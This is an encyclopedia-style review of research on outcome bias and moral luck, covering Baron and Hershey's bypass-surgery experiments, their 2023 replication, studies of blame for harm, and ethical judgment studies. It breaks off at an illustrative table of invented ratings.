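# Outcome bias after 1988: replications, extensions and attempts to reduce it

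## Outcome bias and the repeat of its first experiment

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on its result, even when the result is not evidence of the decision's quality. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist, and John Hershey, a researcher in decision sciences, demonstrated it at the University of Pennsylvania in 1988. Courts, voters and managers often judge choices after learning how they turned out, so the bias could lead them to punish or reward people for luck. Later researchers have looked for it among doctors and basketball coaches, and in moral judgments about people who cause harm.

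Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, opened their first experiment with a case about a bypass operation. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other it fails and the man dies. The physician had the same facts and made the same choice in both versions, so the choice deserves the same rating. Anyone who rates it higher after the success shows outcome bias.

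Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how probable or foreseeable it was beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a story had ended and asking what probability others, ignorant of the ending, would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. In the bypass case, a person with hindsight bias would come to believe after the death that the operation had been riskier than 8%, whereas a person with outcome bias can accept the 8% and still rate the physician's decision lower. Outside the laboratory both biases probably operate together, since a death that looks foreseeable makes the decision look careless. Baron and Hershey stated the probability in the text of the case because they wanted to measure the direct effect of the outcome on the rating.

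### When an outcome is evidence

It is often sensible to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey distinguish actor information, which only the decision maker has, from judge information, which only the person evaluating the decision has, and joint information, which both have. When there is actor information, the outcome gives the evaluator a clue to it. Suppose half the patients who get the bypass face a 2% risk of death and half a 14% risk, an average of 8%, and that physicians can tell the two groups apart but outsiders cannot. An outsider who hears that a patient died should conclude that the patient was very probably in the high-risk half (the odds are 14 to 2), and may fairly think less of the physician who operated. Hearing that a patient survived hardly changes the odds.

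People can also learn something from an outcome that helps with their next decision. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about the deck and should use it when choosing again, whereas drawing from an ordinary deck and putting the card back provides no new information.

Baron and Hershey gave the judge every probability the decision maker had, and then the outcome, so the outcome could reveal nothing more about what the decision maker knew. A participant might still doubt that a real physician would know only an average figure, and Baron and Hershey concede that some may not have believed what they read. They count this as bias too, unless the judge has a good reason for the disbelief. That is debatable for a medical story, where a good reason is easy to think of, so their experiments with cards and roulette wheels are more important than the bypass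 case's fame would suggest.

### The experiments of 1988

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates each rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Baron and Hershey told them to evaluate the decision itself and the quality of thinking behind it. Eight cases concerned heart or liver surgery, with either the physician or the patient deciding, and seven concerned diagnostic tests. The experiment used a within-participants design, in which each participant judges several versions of a case and can see what differs between them. Baron and Hershey placed matching cases as far apart in the list as they could.

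Across the seven matched pairs, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when they ended well. They rated the success higher in 44.3% of the 140 comparisons, the failure higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in 46.4%. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In the bypass case, the physician's mean rating was 0.85 after success and −0.05 after failure. When the patient himself had chosen the operation, the mean fell only from 1.00 to 0.75.

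Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still showed the bias, including four who believed the outcome had not affected them.

A later experiment in the same paper addresses the concern about hidden medical knowledge. Forty students rated decisions about monetary gambles on a scale from −30 to 30, and read that a fair roulette wheel settled every result. In one case, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The man could not have had private knowledge of where the wheel would stop, so these ratings are harder to defend than the ratings of the physician's decision.

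Baron and Hershey also ran a between-participants experiment, in which each participant saw only one version of a case, so nobody could compare the good and bad outcomes. They asked 111 members of a class to imagine another student choosing a deck and drawing a card on behalf of them both, with each winning $20 if the card was red. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix. In two of the four versions, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Among participants who read that the student won both draws, 13 became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. Among those who read that the student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet a student who lost the first draw had better reason to switch than one who won it, because a black card is evidence against the unknown deck.

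### The replication of 2023

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) therefore returned to the bypass case with 692 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. They dropped the other eleven cases and switched to a between-participants design, with four groups that differed in whether the physician or the patient made the decision and whether the outcome was a success or a failure. The change of design is a large departure from a direct replication, which keeps materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, and they themselves graded their replication "close to far".

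Successful decisions again scored higher. Cohen's d expresses a gap of this kind as the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. The physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success (standard deviation 0.84) and 0.45 after failure (standard deviation 1.55), so the calculation runs:

- difference between the means: 1.81 − 0.45 = 1.36
- combined standard deviation: √((0.84² + 1.55²) / 2) ≈ 1.25
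- d ≈ 1.36 / 1.25 ≈ 1.09, which agrees with the published 1.10 to within rounding

That is a large effect by the usual conventions, but the average rating of the physician's decision after failure was still slightly on the "correct" side of zero. Participants also disagreed much more about the failed decision than about the successful one, as the larger standard deviation shows.

The patient's decision received a mean rating of 1.76 after success and 0.90 after failure (d = 0.77). The physician's decision was rated about the same as the patient's after success, but lower after failure. Participants' written comments partly explain this difference. Forty-eight people raised ethical concerns, 45 of them in the physician groups, mostly because they thought the choice belonged to the patient. That objection applies equally whether the man lives or dies, but 29 people raised it after the failure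 and 16 after the success.

### How large the effect is

Aiyer and colleagues used the 1988 means for the same bypass case to calculate a d of 0.53 when the physician decided and 0.21 when the patient did. The interval for the patient figure, −0.23 to 0.66, includes zero. Baron and Hershey had tested the patient's decisions only by pooling the heart and liver cases, and found a reliable gap of 0.48 points.

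The effect sizes from the two experiments may not be comparable, so they don't establish that the effect doubled or tripled in 35 years. The journal's editor wanted the article to state that the replication had matched the original in significance and direction but not in size. In their published *Reply to 2nd R&R decision letter review*, the replication team answered that effect sizes from the two designs are best not compared, partly because researchers use several formulas for repeated ratings and call all of them Cohen's d. The team's own comparison includes a third original estimate, 0.90 for all the scenarios together, which they derived from the test statistic (4.04 divided by the square root of 20). That formula divides the average difference in ratings by how much the difference varies from person to person, whereas the formula behind the 0.53 divides it by the spread of the ratings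 themselves.

The table gives a fairer comparison, using the second formula throughout and adding another study. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018) gave the bypass case to students in Barcelona, some in Spanish and some in English, to see whether a foreign language weakens the bias, and found no sign that it does. They ran the case both ways, with separate samples. The table covers only the physician's decision, and the d values for Vives and colleagues are calculated from their published means and standard deviations. All the scales have seven points, but their labels differ.

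| Study | Design | Participants | Gap in points | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | within | 20 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Vives and colleagues, Spanish | within | 88 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Vives and colleagues, English | within | 88 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Vives and colleagues, Spanish | between | 346 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Vives and colleagues, English | between | 338 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | between | 345 | 1.36 | 1.10 |

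The choice of design made almost no difference in Barcelona, which counts against the idea that the 2023 effect is large simply because participants could no longer repeat an earlier answer. Comprehension checks are another possible explanation. Before rating anything, the 2023 participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which drew their attention to the outcome and may have led them to think it was supposed to matter. The replication team acknowledge this possibility but say that removing or reordering such checks made no difference in their other replications. The samples and scale labels also differed. The direction of the effect is secure, but a d of 1.10 looks like the top of the range for this case and should not be treated as typical.

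A much larger survey also points to a more moderate effect. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers, ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure, and a later wave gave similar results. The survey was not an exact repeat, because its wording lists two death rates, 8% and 2%, in the same order as success and failure. If the 2% rate went with the failed operation, participants rated the safer choice lower.

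### Whether participants accept the standard

Most of the students in 1988 agreed that they should ignore the outcome when judging a decision, even though it affected their ratings, but most participants in 2023 disagreed. After rating the decision, the 2023 participants were asked whether they should take the outcome into account, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average answer was above 4 in all four groups. Only 44 of the 705 people who completed the survey answered 1 or 2, and those 44 still rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96, d = 0.64, p = .03).

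Aiyer and colleagues treat this as a repeat of the finding that people show the bias even when it goes against their own principles, and suggest that the bias may be unconscious. At one point in their discussion they describe the 44 as the participants who think outcomes are important, which reverses the scale. The evidence is weak because the group is small and the question came after the rating, when the outcome could already have influenced the answer. Participants who had read about a success gave outcomes more importance than those who had read about a failure (4.44 against 4.20). People who said "no" after a success may therefore differ from people who said "no" after a failure in more than the story they read.

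The majority's answer also affects whether "bias" is the right word. In 1988, participants could be called biased by their own standard, because they said that outcomes should not count and then counted them. Most participants in 2023 did what they said they should do, so calling them biased requires an argument that their standard is wrong. Baron and Hershey argue that a result cannot make a choice better or worse, because the person choosing cannot use a result that does not yet exist. This seems right about the quality of a decision, but participants' ratings cannot establish it.

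Participants may also have taken "take the outcome into account" to mean weighing the possible outcomes, death during surgery or five more years of life, as any competent evaluator should. However, some of Baron and Hershey's own participants defended the use of outcomes on plainly mistaken grounds. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

Researchers have argued for decades about whether to call the effect a bias. Hershey and Baron complained in 1992 that research on judgment by outcomes had failed to establish one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that one can study such judgments without deciding whether they are errors. The neutral term "outcome effect" covers any difference in judgment produced by changing only the outcome, whether or not it is an error. The bypass data show an outcome effect beyond reasonable doubt,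 and that effect is a bias if one accepts Baron and Hershey's standard and believes that the 8% was all the physician knew.

### Other measures and other cases

Aiyer and colleagues added two questions to try to explain the effect. Participants held the decision-maker more responsible after success than after failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a 7-point scale), the opposite of what the team had predicted. They also thought it more likely that most people would choose the operation when it had succeeded (4.04 against 3.78 on a 5-point scale). In an exploratory analysis that the team had not preregistered, this belief about other people accounted for about 15% of the outcome's effect on ratings, while responsibility accounted for none. The team calls the evidence "fairly weak" in the supplement to *Outcomes affect evaluations of decision quality*. Since every participant rated the decision first,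 some may have adjusted their guess about other people to fit the rating they had just given.

Neither the original nor the replication included a group that was not told the outcome, so these data cannot show whether success raises the rating, failure lowers it, or both. The replication also used a single story about one physician, one patient and one operation, so its results are precise only for that case.

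In *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) asked 181 doctors and medical students to judge a friend who gives up a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss. On the betting questions, 86 of them favoured winners over losers, 86 showed no net difference and nine favoured losers. Medical training therefore does not remove the effect, even when the outcome is plainly due to chance. Vives and colleagues had 159 people choose between two brokers with stated chances of success. Twenty minutes later, participants learned whether their own imaginary investment had gained or lost €750. Those who read the problem in Spanish rated their decision 6.28 out of 7 after a gain and 4.93 after a loss.

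### Coaches after narrow losses

Professional basketball offers a test of outcome bias outside written scenarios, among coaches who have strong reasons to judge well. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, treated a change of starting line-up as a sign that a coach had revised his strategy. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, in more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17 percent more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lose by one point and teams that win by one point have nearly the same winning record in the five games before and the five games after. According to the paper's journal version, coaches reacted this way even to expected losses. The closest parallel to the bypass case comes from free throws, because a coach has almost no control over how well the opponents shoot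 them. When opponents made 80 percent instead of 70 percent, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. This effect is small, and changing the line-up is not the same as rating the old one. A coach who knows he was unlucky may still make a change to satisfy an owner who judges him by results, in which case the bias would be the owner's.

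## Blame for harm and the role of prior fault

People also blame someone more for the same act when it happens to cause worse harm. Alicke and Davis (1989) showed this with a story about a man who comes home early and hears noises upstairs, although his wife and daughter are away. He fetches his gun, opens the door of his daughter's room, sees a shadow move and fires, killing a man. In one version the dead man is a burglar, and in the other he is an innocent family friend. According to Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin's *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (2023), participants rated the shooter's blame at 3.61 on average for killing the burglar and 5.78 for killing the friend, on a scale from 0 to 10. The punishment they thought he deserved rose from 2.53 to 4.53.

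Garmess did not know who was behind the door. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, in which people judge someone differently because of factors outside that person's control. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made it a central problem in ethics. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control, yet it also seems natural to blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely.

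Unlike the bypass case, the Garmess story gives no probability, so readers must judge how likely the noise was to have come from a burglar. Garmess may also have been at fault before anyone knew who Drake was, since he fired without calling out. Researchers call such fault prior culpability, and they disagree about whether the outcome still affects blame without it.

### A gun, a bat or no weapon

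Enzle and Hawkins (1992) gave half of their Canadian participants a version in which Garmess carries a baseball bat, which people consider less negligent than carrying a gun. When Garmess had the gun, participants blamed him more for killing the friend than for killing the burglar, but when he had the bat, the victim's identity made no difference. Enzle and Hawkins concluded that a bad outcome adds blame only if the person was already seriously negligent.

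Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis (2004) disagreed, in *On the Robustness of Outcome Bias: No Constraint by Prior Culpability*. According to Nobes and colleagues, Mazzocco's team repeated the experiment with 219 participants, again varying both the weapon and the victim. The gun raised ratings of negligence, blame and punishment, so prior fault did affect the judgments. But participants also judged Garmess more harshly for killing the friend, whichever weapon he used. The outcome accounted for a modest 11% of the variation in punishment and 7% of the variation in blame. In the team's fourth study, Garmess had no weapon and only called out, so he could not have foreseen that Drake would die. Participants still blamed him slightly but significantly more when Drake was innocent.

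Mazzocco and colleagues found this tendency "difficult to reconcile with any standards of judgmental rationality or reasonableness". They explained it with Alicke's (2000) theory of culpable control. According to this theory, people first want to blame someone for a harmful outcome, and then interpret the evidence about causes and states of mind in a way that supports the blame. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) illustrates the second step with an earlier experiment about a driver who has an accident while speeding home. Participants named him as the primary cause more often if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, although his motive did not affect how the accident happened. If the theory is right, people who call Garmess more negligent after he kills the friend are justifying blame they have already assigned.

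### Negligence inferred from harm

A rival explanation reverses this order. People may learn of the bad outcome, infer that the person must have been careless, and blame them for the carelessness. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, tested this with a story that Martin and Cushman used in 2016. A driver named Cynthia steers through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. In one version the pile hides sticks, and in the other it hides two children, whom she kills. In the 2016 study, 85% of participants gave her no punishment for hitting the sticks, while 94% wanted to punish her for killing the children, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison.

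The original story leaves out whether Cynthia took care, so Nobes and Martin wrote versions in which she was reckless, negligent, or not negligent because she had to drive through the leaves to avoid a car accident. They kept the original for comparison. Their 343 participants rated Cynthia about as negligent in the original story as in the version where her negligence was explicit. This is a problem for many older experiments, because participants who read nothing about carelessness may have assumed it.

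The results for blame fit the negligence explanation well. Cynthia's level of care had a large effect on blame (partial η², a measure of explained variation, was 0.31), and the outcome had a very small one (0.02). Punishment followed a different pattern:

- When Cynthia was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks, 5% of participants sent her to jail.
- When she was not negligent but killed the children, 34% did.
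- When she was negligent or reckless and killed the children, 80% did.

Nobes and Martin conclude that people punish severely when, and only when, the driver is negligent and the outcome is bad. "Only when" is too strong for this experiment, in which a third of participants jailed a driver who had no safe alternative. In their second study, with 341 participants, 18% did.

Nobes and colleagues then returned to Garmess. In their first experiment, 300 mostly British participants read the versions with the gun and the bat. Mediation analysis divided the effect of the outcome into an indirect part, which ran through perceived negligence, and a direct part, which did not. Participants gave Garmess 2.00 points more punishment when he killed the friend. The indirect part was 1.66 points and the direct part was only 0.31, which was not significant. For blame, the total effect was 1.12 points, with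 an indirect part of 1.68 and a direct part of −0.59. Among participants who considered Garmess equally negligent, then, those who read that he had killed the friend blamed him slightly less.

That negative figure is odd and may reflect a weakness in the method. If "negligent" and "blameworthy" are partly two words for the same disapproval, ratings of one will account for ratings of the other whichever comes first. Nobes and colleagues reply that they varied Garmess's weapon as well as measuring how negligent people thought he was, and that the weapon affected all the judgments. This shows that real differences in care influence blame, but not that the extra negligence people perceive after a bad outcome comes before the blame. Nobes and colleagues accept that the influence may run in both directions.

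Their second experiment, with 241 participants, sharpened the contrasts. The burglar now escapes unharmed, and in a new version Garmess is unarmed and only calls out, which startles Drake on the stairs, and Drake falls and dies if he is the friend. The outcome strongly affected punishment when Garmess had a gun or a bat, and this time perceived negligence explained only part of the effect. When he was unarmed, the outcome had no significant effect on blame, wrongness or punishment.

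Nobes and colleagues take the unarmed result as evidence against Mazzocco and colleagues. But only 81 people read that version, and a test of that size would miss a small true effect (d = 0.3) about three times in four. Mazzocco and colleagues had reported only a slight effect, so the two results are compatible. The experiments with weapons are also inconclusive. Enzle and Hawkins found an outcome effect on blame only with the gun, while Mazzocco and colleagues found it with both weapons. Nobes and colleagues found it only with the bat in their first experiment and with both weapons in their second. They suggest that attitudes to guns in Canada, the United States and Britain may explain some of these differences. Prior fault clearly makes the outcome matter more, at least for punishment, but it is still uncertain whether the effect on blame ever falls to zero.

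### Estimates of risk after the event

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), attribute the effect of bad outcomes on perceived negligence to hindsight bias. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version, Anna returns to find her son drowned. In the other, Beth returns to find him standing where she left him. Participants who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, and those who read about Beth put it at 47%. Participants did not think Anna had known more about the danger than Beth had, but they agreed more strongly that Anna should have believed an accident was likely, which is how Kneer and Machery measured negligence.

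Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), followed this up in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a strawberry farmer named Ms Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Participants who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely (d = 0.66), thought Ms Russel more negligent (d = 0.61) and blamed her more (d = 0.70). When Kneer and Skoczeń controlled for negligence and for how likely a flood should have seemed to Ms Russel, the outcome no longer significantly affected blame, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

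They then tried to stop the outcome from raising estimates of the risk, and repeated everything with a second story about a man who speeds through an intersection. The table shows the effect (Cohen's d) that the outcome still had on blame and punishment.

| What participants read | Flood, blame | Flood, punishment | Speeding, blame | Speeding, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
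| One ending, second sample | 0.94 | 1.22 | – | – |
| One ending, after estimating the risk | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Both endings, then which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
| One ending, plus an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Two people side by side, one per ending | 0.49 | 0.63 | below 0.28 | 0.74 |

Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped least. Across both stories, it reduced the outcome's effect on punishment but did not significantly reduce its effect on blame. Showing people both endings worked better. In the flood story, it cut the effect on blame by about half and the effect on punishment by nearly two thirds, compared with the second sample, which Kneer and Skoczeń collected for that purpose. The expert's testimony that the chance of a flood had been 5% cut both effects by almost half.

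The expert's testimony gives every participant a stated probability, as in the bypass case. With it, ratings of risk and negligence no longer differed significantly between outcomes, yet participants still blamed Ms Russel more after the deaths. Kneer and Skoczeń infer that this remaining effect cannot come from differing views of her risk or her state of mind. That is a little too strong, because small differences remained in perceived negligence (d = 0.28) and in how safe she had reason to feel (d = 0.25), and 169 participants are too few to rule them out. Still, some of the effect on blame probably comes directly from the outcome.

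Another study found no sign that hindsight explains the effect. *Looking back on the London Olympics* reports an internet survey about the decision to award the 2012 Games to London. People's views of how successful the Games had been and how foreseeable that success was each affected their rating of the decision, but neither did so by influencing the other. The survey asked about a decision that turned out well, so it doesn't contradict the findings on negligence and harm, but it suggests that hindsight may not explain ratings of decisions like those in the bypass case.

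Nobes and colleagues accept that outcomes change estimates of risk but deny that this has to be a bias. Most readers of the story assume, as Garmess does, that the noise comes from a burglar. Nothing prompts them to question this if Drake is a burglar, but if he is a friend, they realise that Garmess could have made a terrible mistake and should have checked. On this view, they are sensibly revising their opinion in light of new information. Kneer and Skoczeń's results also fit this explanation, since reading both endings alerts everyone to the possible harm.

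But Garmess risked shooting an innocent person in both versions, and he had the same chance to think of that risk. If readers of the burglar version overlook it, they are judging him too leniently. Their reasoning may be understandable given what came to mind, but because the two groups rate him differently, at least one group must still be wrong.

### Lucky and unlucky people side by side

Most experiments on blame show each participant one ending, much as real judges see only what actually happened. Kneer and Machery also asked 95 participants to rate both mothers. Of these, 89% rated Anna and Beth equally for wrongness and 87% for blame, but only 64% for punishment. Kneer and Machery repeated this with 320 participants and a story about two toymakers who use paint without testing it for lead. In one case three children die, and in the other the paint is harmless. This time, 89% of participants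 rated the toymakers equally for wrongness, 83% for blame and 55% for punishment.

In the bath story, the average effects also shrank when people saw both mothers:

- wrongness: from d = 0.44 to 0.16
- blame: from 0.39 to 0.24
- punishment: from 0.79 to 0.47

Kneer and Machery conclude that blaming unlucky people more is a performance error, a judgment that people would not endorse on reflection. They add that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck largely disappears, because most people don't blame the unlucky person more when they compare the lucky and unlucky cases.

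People who rate two nearly identical stories in a row may simply repeat their first rating, as some of Baron and Hershey's students did. Kneer and Machery can partly answer this objection, because they asked another 121 people about the principle without any story. About three quarters agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, and differ only in luck, are equally blameworthy. Just over half agreed that they deserve equal punishment.

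These answers seem to conflict with the 2023 replication of the bypass experiment, in which most participants said they should take the outcome into account. But the questions were different. Kneer and Machery specified that only chance separated the two people, whereas participants judging the physician could have taken "the outcome" to include what it revealed about him. People may be more willing to ignore luck when they are told explicitly that the difference is due to luck.

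The majorities also vary from story to story. When Kneer and Skoczeń ran the same comparison, 86% of participants blamed the two speeding drivers equally, but the majority was smaller for the two farmers, and the average difference in blame between the farmers was still substantial. Researchers also disagree about whether to group blame with wrongness or with punishment. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, group it with punishment, as a judgment that depends heavily on outcomes, and cite Cushman's 2008 experiments. Some of the disagreement is probably about wording, since Cushman asked how much blame a person deserves, while Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy the person was for the act. For example, a reckless driver who hits nobody is blameworthy for driving recklessly, but there is no death to blame him for.

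### When harsher punishment may be justified

The three explanations differ on whether people make a mistake when they blame the unlucky more. If culpable control is right, they do, because they blame first and then find reasons to fit. If hindsight bias is the cause, their mistake is in estimating the risk, and their blame would be reasonable if the estimate were correct. Nobes and colleagues think people who revise their view of someone's negligence are mostly reasoning well. The evidence favours some role for perceived negligence and risk, since changing the information about either changes the outcome effect. It is weaker on whether hindsight bias or sensible revision is responsible.

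Punishment has to be considered separately from blame, because many people still punish the unlucky person more after seeing both cases. Kneer and Machery point out that punishment has purposes besides matching blame, such as deterring others, and that these may depend on the harm done. Most Western legal systems punish a reckless driver who kills more severely than one who does not. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, whose argument Nobes and Martin discuss, compares such a driver to a gambler. Two roulette players who take the same risk cannot complain if one wins and the other loses, and in his view someone who chooses to endanger others can fairly be blamed and punished if harm results. This argument does not apply to a driver who had no choice, so it cannot justify participants' decisions to jail Cynthia when she was avoiding an accident.

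Nobes and Martin see the unfairness mainly in how people treat the lucky. Their participants thought a negligent driver who hit only sticks was blameworthy but still let her off. A judge who ignores luck would punish her as much as an equally negligent driver who killed children.

Even if outcomes should count towards punishment, people may give them too much weight. In both of Kneer and Skoczeń's stories, the outcome's effect on punishment fell by about half when participants saw the lucky and unlucky person together. A belief that worse harm deserves a harsher penalty could explain the remaining effect, but it doesn't readily explain why the effect shrank once participants could see that the two had acted alike.

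## Ethical judgments: the original studies and their replications

The physician, the driver and the farmer in the earlier experiments did not set out to wrong anyone. Other researchers have asked how people judge someone who knowingly does something questionable, such as hiding a defect from a buyer, when luck decides whether it causes harm. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, who both worked at Harvard Business School, co-wrote two papers on this question. The later paper has failed a replication, and Bazerman no longer stands by it.

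### Hidden defects and bad weather

In *No harm, no foul*, Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008) reported that people condemn the same behaviour more when it turns out badly, even if chance determines the result. They also found that people blame the person more and punish more harshly. An early version contained two studies, and the April 2009 revision contained six.

Reuters Events' *Why motives matter less than results* explains the finding with a house sale. The seller knows that the basement is prone to water damage but doesn't tell the buyer, who renovates the basement as soon as he moves in. A few months later, a flash flood ruins it. In a second version, there is a drought instead, and the basement stays dry. The seller hid the same fact in both versions and had no control over the weather, but people are more likely to condemn him after the flood.

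The seller did something wrong before the weather had any effect, whereas the physician in the bypass case did not. The flooded buyer can reasonably ask for higher damages because he lost more, but his loss doesn't make the seller more dishonest. If people are rating dishonesty, their mistake may be judging the seller too leniently after the drought, much as Nobes and Martin's participants did with the negligent driver who hit only sticks.

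Reuters Events suggests that this leniency also explains why people are slow to report a colleague's misconduct, because they wait to see whether any harm follows. That is plausible, but ratings of written stories cannot show it, because someone deciding whether to report a colleague also has to consider retaliation and whether they can prove the misconduct.

In the early version, ethical ratings of the behaviour statistically accounted for the differences in blame and punishment. Gino and colleagues therefore propose that the outcome affects the ethical judgment, which then affects the penalty. The evidence for that order has the same weakness as the evidence on negligence, which is that the ratings may overlap in meaning.

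### Changing one's mind after the outcome

The second study in the early version tested whether people condemn the seller after a flood because they misremember what they would have thought of him before it. According to the abstract, as quoted by the blog Overcoming Bias, participants rated behaviour as less ethical after a bad result "even if they saw that behavior as acceptable before they knew its consequences". Gino and colleagues concluded that the effect does not depend on faulty memory, and that people consider it entirely appropriate to let the outcome determine their view. The second conclusion fits Aiyer and colleagues' 2023 replication of the bypass experiment, in which most participants said that outcomes should count.

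A commenter on the blog objected that such a change of mind can be rational. How ethical an act is depends partly on what the person should have expected to happen, and people learn what to expect by seeing what happens. Participants who read about a bad result have seen one more case in which the act led to harm.

How far one case should move them depends on how much they knew already. Suppose a participant thinks that a practice causes harm 10% of the time:

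- If that belief is worth ten observed cases, one of them harmful, another harmful case raises the estimate to 2 in 11, or about 18%.
- If it is worth 100 cases, ten of them harmful, another raises the estimate to 11 in 101, or about 11%.

The objection is therefore strongest for unfamiliar practices, where people have little other information to judge by. In an example from Reuters Events, a toy company sells a product made in China that kills six children, and people presume that the company had inside knowledge of the danger. This inference about what Baron and Hershey call actor information may well be correct. But the objection fails if participants know that a coin toss or another chance process with known odds decided the result, so the studies in which chance determined the outcome are the most important in the paper.

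Other commenters argued about whether professionals make the same mistake. One asked whether any bank had ever dismissed a rogue trader for making too much profit. Another, who had worked in the futures and options trade, had seen a trader fired for unhedged strategies that were making money. This commenter thought the bias disappears in people who place a hundred bets a day. But the fired trader had just received a large bonus for those strategies, so at least part of the firm was rewarding the outcome. Basketball coaches also get frequent feedback, yet they change their line-ups more after narrow losses than after narrow wins.

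The blog post's broader conclusion was that morality looks more like a social convention about whom to blame than a guide to making decisions. The findings don't require this, because a person can use one standard when choosing what to do and another when deciding who should pay for the damage, and the second standard may reasonably depend on what happened.

*Assessing ethical behavior* reports two studies of performance appraisal that found a similar effect with a different kind of rating. Undergraduate business students in the first study and MBA students with full-time jobs in the second read short cases and rated the person in each on a behaviour observation scale, a form meant to record what someone did. In both studies, the results the person had achieved influenced the ratings of ethical behaviour. The raters' own ethical beliefs did not significantly change the size of the effect.

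### The analytic mindset and the 2024 replication

The revised version of *No harm, no foul* adds a more hopeful claim, that "a rational, analytic mindset" can override intuition in ethical judgments. On this account, a bad outcome produces an immediate feeling that the act was wrong, and deliberate reasoning can correct that feeling. Someone reasoning this way about the house sale would see that the seller knew and did the same things whether a flood or a drought followed, and would condemn him equally in both cases.

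Kneer and Machery's side-by-side comparisons fit this account. But accepting a principle may not be enough to prevent the bias, since Baron and Hershey's students showed it even when they agreed that outcomes should not count. Seeing the other outcome may help more than deciding to think analytically, because people judging a single case would have to imagine that outcome to make the comparison.

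In *Outcome Bias in Evaluations of Ethical Decisions*, Aiyer, Chan and Feldman (2024) tested *No harm, no foul* directly with a replication and added extensions. The failed replication discussed below tested a different prediction from a different paper.

### Identified victims

Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010), in *Nameless + harmless = blameless*, studied the effect of having an identifiable victim as well as the effect of the outcome. They reported five laboratory studies in which participants judged behaviour as more unethical, and were more willing to punish it, when it led to a bad result and also when it had an identifiable victim.

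The second claim builds on the identifiable victim effect, the idea that people care more about a particular victim than a statistical one. Small and Loewenstein (2003) point out in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that this is hard to demonstrate because identifying a victim usually means describing them. If donors give more to a sick girl with a name, an age and a photograph than to "sick children", they may be responding to her age or her face.

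Small and Loewenstein solved this problem by determining who the victim was without giving any personal information. For example, a draw might decide which of ten strangers will lose $10. After the draw, people know that the victim is number seven, but nothing else about that person. If they are more generous than they were before the draw, they are responding to identification alone. Small and Loewenstein reported that even this very weak form of identification has an effect.

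Gino and colleagues argue that neither harm nor identifiability should affect a rational judgment of ethics if the judge and the decision maker have the same information. For harm, this is Baron and Hershey's standard applied to ethics. For identifiability, it is more debatable. If the judge learns the victim's name only afterwards, the name is no evidence about the wrongdoer. But a wrongdoer who knew exactly whom he was going to hurt may have shown more callousness than one who knew only that someone would suffer. The judge could then have a reason to condemn him more, even though the judge and the wrongdoer have the same information.

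### The prediction in Study 2

Study 2 combined the two factors. Observers rated how ethical a decision was when chance had influenced its outcome. The outcome affected their ratings more when the victim was identified. This is an interaction, meaning that the size of one factor's effect depends on the other.

Testing the prediction requires four combinations of outcome and victim. The ratings below are invented to show the predicted pattern. They use a scale from 1 (not at all unethical) to 7 (extremely unethical).

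| | Victim not identified | Victim identified |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Harm | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0.4 | 1.0 |

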